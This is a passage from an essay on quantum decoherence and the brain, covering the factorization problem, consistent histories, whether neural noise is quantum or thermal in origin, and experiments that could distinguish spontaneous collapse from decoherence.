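Filling the table with the energies in order gives 1/4, the lowest value any arrangement can give. But a state of definite energy never changes. If one of these parts were a neuron whose two levels were firing and resting, a firing neuron would fire forever. Dividing the universe into maximally independent objects therefore stops all change, which Tegmark calls the Quantum Zeno Paradox. Real objects are less independent. For example, a baseball's kinetic energy depends on its momentum, which does not commute with the position-dependent forces acting on it.

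Tegmark suggests that we could use the requirements of consciousness to identify the right division. A conscious system must store and process information, be fairly independent of its surroundings, and not consist of nearly independent parts. He has not found a set of requirements that works. The last requirement alone allows at most a quarter of a bit of integrated information. Even if his approach succeeded, decoherence alone would not draw the boundary, because the division would depend partly on what it takes to be an observer.

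Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, try to find the division between system and environment without mentioning observers. Given a Hamiltonian, an initial state and the sizes of the two parts, they compare possible divisions using two entropies. One measures how entangled the system becomes with its environment, and the other measures how much the system's pointer observable spreads out. The best division minimizes the larger of these entropies.

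For most Hamiltonians, no division into system and environment behaves classically. The interaction between a two-level system and an environment with 1,000 levels can contain about three million terms, each pairing a Pauli operator (X, Y or Z) on the system with an environmental operator. A pointer observable must commute with the system's part of every term. If both X and Z appear, paired with different environmental operators, no observable of the system meets this condition, and the system becomes entangled with the environment whatever state it starts in. In Carroll and Singh's illustration, Schrödinger's cat would then split into a number of branches exponential in Avogadro's number, instead of two.

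This is a good answer to the charge that decoherence is circular. If the universe's Hamiltonian is one of the rare ones that allow classical behaviour, the division into parts follows from a physical fact. But Carroll and Singh assume the sizes of the parts and an unentangled starting state, and their method works only in principle, since nobody could apply it to the whole universe.

Cristi Stoica argues that no such procedure can give a unique answer. The proof in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) uses operations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged, including the passage of time. Suppose a procedure finds the right division for the state the universe will have in an hour. Moving that state and its division back by an hour gives the present state a division that meets the same conditions. Relative to this second division, the present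 state describes the world as it will be in an hour. A defender could reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, like maps with different orientations. But such maps show the same things, while the two descriptions can disagree about whether a neuron is firing now.

Whether energy levels alone determine how a system divides into subsystems is still disputed. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) takes it as established that spatial subsystems can emerge from energy levels alone, and argues that causal order can too, under certain constraints. Stoica had already objected, in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024), that energy levels do not fix a unique division. He added that even a Hamiltonian, a state and a division cannot describe our world without further observables and their physical meaning.

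Neuroscientists can ignore this problem because they already know that brains consist of particles in space whose interactions depend on distance. Given those facts, einselection explains why anatomy and voltage leave records, but it has not yet explained the facts.

### Many consistent sets of histories

Robert Griffiths, Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed consistent histories, a different way to describe a closed universe. A history is a list of events at successive times, such as a neuron resting and then firing a millisecond later. Alternative histories form a consistent set if they do not interfere, so that their probabilities add as classical probabilities do.

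But many different sets pass this test. Suppose an isolated neuron starts in |F⟩, nothing changes it, and a later measurement of X gives +1. In one consistent set of histories, which uses Z to describe the time in between, the neuron was certainly firing. In another, which uses X, the neuron certainly had X = +1. Both descriptions follow from the same data, but no consistent set combines them.

Dowker and Kent, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, show that the freedom to choose among consistent sets of histories undermines the prediction of a classical world. Many consistent sets describe nothing like a classical world, and a set that has been classical until now generally does not stay classical when extended into the future. Its histories could describe an electrode as clicking or silent today and use superpositions of clicking and silence tomorrow. *Quasiclassical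 Dynamics in a Closed Quantum System* goes further and constructs infinitely many consistent sets in which our own history is the only classical one.

Gell-Mann and Hartle argue that creatures like us, whose evolution is best described in nearly classical terms, will naturally perceive a world that stays classical. Dowker and Kent reply that this argument relies on a theory of experience that nobody has, and conclude that quantum mechanics needs an additional principle to select the right set of histories. According to *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017), defenders of the approach typically answer that it gives probabilities within each set and makes no claim about which sets are realised. This answer is coherent, but it leaves unexplained why the surgeon's next experience will be of a click or silence.

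Zurek's account can supply a selection principle. If histories must consist of events that leave many records in the environment, tomorrow's superpositions of clicking and silence are excluded. But applying this principle again requires dividing the system from its environment, so solving the factorization problem would help here too.

### Whether a decohered brain is deterministic

Even with the division settled, a system that looks classical need not behave predictably. Decoherence removes interference between alternatives but leaves their probabilities in place. Sánchez Cañizares (2016), in *Neuroscience and quantum mechanics*, makes this point about the brain and reports the view that some quantum indeterminacy could grow large enough to have visible effects.

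A neuron close to its threshold could amplify a molecular event in this way. Suppose spikes reach 100 of its synapses at once, each synapse releases transmitter with probability 0.3, and each release raises the neuron's voltage by 0.2 millivolts. The average rise is 6 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 0.9 millivolts. If the threshold is 6 millivolts away, the neuron fires about half the time, depending on which synapses happen to release.

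Ion channels also open and close at random. If each of 10,000 sodium channels has a 1 per cent chance of being open, about 100 will be open at any moment, give or take 10. A single open channel carries a current of roughly one picoampere, which shifts the voltage by about 1 millivolt in a small neuron with a resistance of one gigaohm, and by 0.1 millivolts in a larger one with a tenth of the resistance. One molecule can therefore determine whether a small neuron fires, if the neuron is already close to threshold. If the extra spike reached 1,000 other neurons and raised each one's chance of firing by one percentage point, it would cause ten further spikes on average, although inhibitory neurons would counteract some of them.

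These figures show that randomness in molecules can affect spikes, but heat could be the source of the randomness. A channel opens when part of the protein gets over an energy barrier. Thermal motion usually pushes it over, and quantum tunnelling becomes the main route only below a temperature of about

ħω/(2πk_B),

where ω measures how sharply curved the top of the barrier is. For a heavy segment of protein with ω = 10¹² per second, this temperature is about 1 kelvin. At the body's 310 kelvin, quantum effects would change the rate of crossing by only about 0.003 per cent. For a hydrogen nucleus with ω = 2 × 10¹⁴ per second, the temperature is about 240 kelvin, and tunnelling could roughly double the rate at 310 kelvin. Tunnelling could therefore matter in a step that moves a hydrogen nucleus, but hardly at all in the larger movements that open a channel.

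Thermal motion also far exceeds the quantum uncertainty in Stapp's argument about transmitter release. As a calcium ion travels to the release site, water scatters it over a distance about 300 times the quantum spread he calculates.

This is a strong case that tunnelling and coherence have little effect on how often channels open or synapses release. It does not show that each event had a classical cause, because thermal motion is itself subject to quantum uncertainty. A slight change in where two molecules collide changes the directions in which they move apart. If a water molecule's position starts out uncertain by 0.03 nanometres, its wavelength in Tegmark's estimate, and each collision only doubles the uncertainty, then after four collisions the uncertainty exceeds the molecule's width of about 0.3 nanometres. At the collision rate in the same estimate, that takes less than a tenth of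 a picosecond. By this calculation, much of what looks like thermal noise in a neuron is amplified quantum uncertainty.

Decoherence prevents these alternative arrangements of molecules from interfering, but does not reduce them to one. Zurek describes a simulation of a chaotic system, a particle driven back and forth between two wells. After eight cycles, the quantum distribution only vaguely resembled the classical one. A modest amount of decoherence made the two much more alike, but the result was still a spread of possibilities. Researchers can recover something close to a single classical path by modelling a continuous measurement, but Zurek regards this as an extra ingredient because the model does not explain the measurement.

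Whether the brain is deterministic depends on how one explains single outcomes. In Everett's theory, the whole state evolves deterministically, and people experience chance because they find themselves in one branch. In collapse theories, the chance is usually real. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, the particles' exact positions determine every spike. *Analog Explorations of Quantum State Measurement* (2026) presents another deterministic model, in which outcomes look random only because observers do not know the value of a hidden variable.

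None of this favors quantum-state accounts of the mind, because a classical model with a random number generator can reproduce the same spike statistics. Sánchez Cañizares argues that because decoherence does not select a single outcome, standard physics rules out identifying the mind with a classically functioning brain. But decoherence doesn't select a single outcome for a thunderstorm either. If a thunderstorm can be a pattern of moving air despite that gap, the gap doesn't prevent the mind from being a pattern of firing neurons.

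### What experiments could decide

Ordinary brain recordings cannot distinguish between most of these accounts. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) points out that, after decoherence, quantum theory predicts the same observations as it would for a mixture in which one alternative has already occurred. It argues that any single-world interpretation will either adopt this description or propose a process with an equivalent result. Zurek's theory, many minds and de Broglie–Bohm theory therefore predict the same spikes with the same frequencies. Pearce's account does too, because it relies on the same Schrödinger equation as Zurek's. The accounts of Georgiev and of D'Ariano and Faggin also make the same predictions, unless an experiment isolates a system well enough to test the single outcomes they assume.

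Collapse theories make different predictions for well-isolated objects. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle localises spontaneously at random, about once every 10¹⁶ seconds. When one particle in an object localises, it ends a superposition of the whole object in two places. For places much more than 100 nanometres apart, and counting only protons and neutrons, the average wait is 10¹⁶ seconds divided by their number:

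| Object | Protons and neutrons | Average wait for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-60 molecule | 720 | 440,000 years |
| One million sodium ions | 23 million | 14 years |
| Speck of dust, 17 billionths of a gram | 10¹⁶ | 1 second |
| One gram of matter | 6 × 10²³ | 17 billionths of a second |

The ions that cross a neuron's membrane move only about 10 nanometres, which would lengthen the wait for a collapse to more than 5,000 years. In this theory, a firing neuron therefore decoheres long before its own ions could cause a collapse. The superposition spreads to the tissue, the electrode and the screen until enough matter has moved far enough to cause one. By then the environment has already recorded the spike, so the collapse leaves the same kinds of records that Everett's theory predicts, at the same frequencies.

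Physicists have to look for the difference in simpler objects. Zurek cites interference experiments with carbon-60 and with electric currents in superconductors that involve very large numbers of electrons. Mass alone does not make an object classical. A gravitational-wave detector can weigh a ton and still need a quantum description, because the relevant movements are only about 10⁻¹⁷ centimetres. By contrast, a one-gram object at room temperature, in a superposition of two positions a centimetre apart, would decohere about 10⁴⁰ times faster than friction would slow it.

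Decoherence and collapse both remove interference, but experimenters can distinguish them by reducing disturbances from the environment. Decoherence caused by gas weakens as they pump the gas out, and decoherence caused by heat radiation weakens as they cool the apparatus, whereas spontaneous collapse would continue at the same rate. Experimenters would have evidence for collapse if interference still disappeared after they had accounted for every known disturbance, and disappeared faster for heavier objects in the way a collapse theory predicts. Such collapses would also shake matter slightly and make charged particles emit faint radiation. Experimenters can look for both effects without creating a large superposition.

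Kastner objects that existing decoherence experiments do not confirm Zurek's explanation. In one series, Jean-Michel Raimond, Michel Brune and Serge Haroche created superpositions of electromagnetic fields in a cavity and watched the interference fade at the rates predicted for different numbers of photons. She is right that fading alone does not show that both alternatives still exist, but restoring the interference would. Zurek describes a thought experiment in which one magnet splits a beam of atoms by spin and another recombines it. If a detector records an atom's path, recombining the beam does not restore the original state, but an experimenter could restore it by also reversing the detector's response. Success would show that recording the path had not caused a collapse.

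Repeating this with larger detectors would test collapse at larger scales. Experimenters cannot do this with a brain, because light scattered from the brain carries records away and nobody can catch up with it. But if interference survived in isolated objects that should collapse according to Penrose's theory or Georgiev's energy threshold, the proposal that predicted the collapse would be wrong. Zurek's account, many minds and de Broglie–Bohm theory would all remain possible. Finding a spontaneous collapse would instead refute Pearce's assumption that the Schrödinger equation never fails, along with the Everettian theory that Neven and colleagues use. Experimenters would still have to find out whether collapse has anything to do with experience, since it would occur in a speck of dust as well as in a brain.
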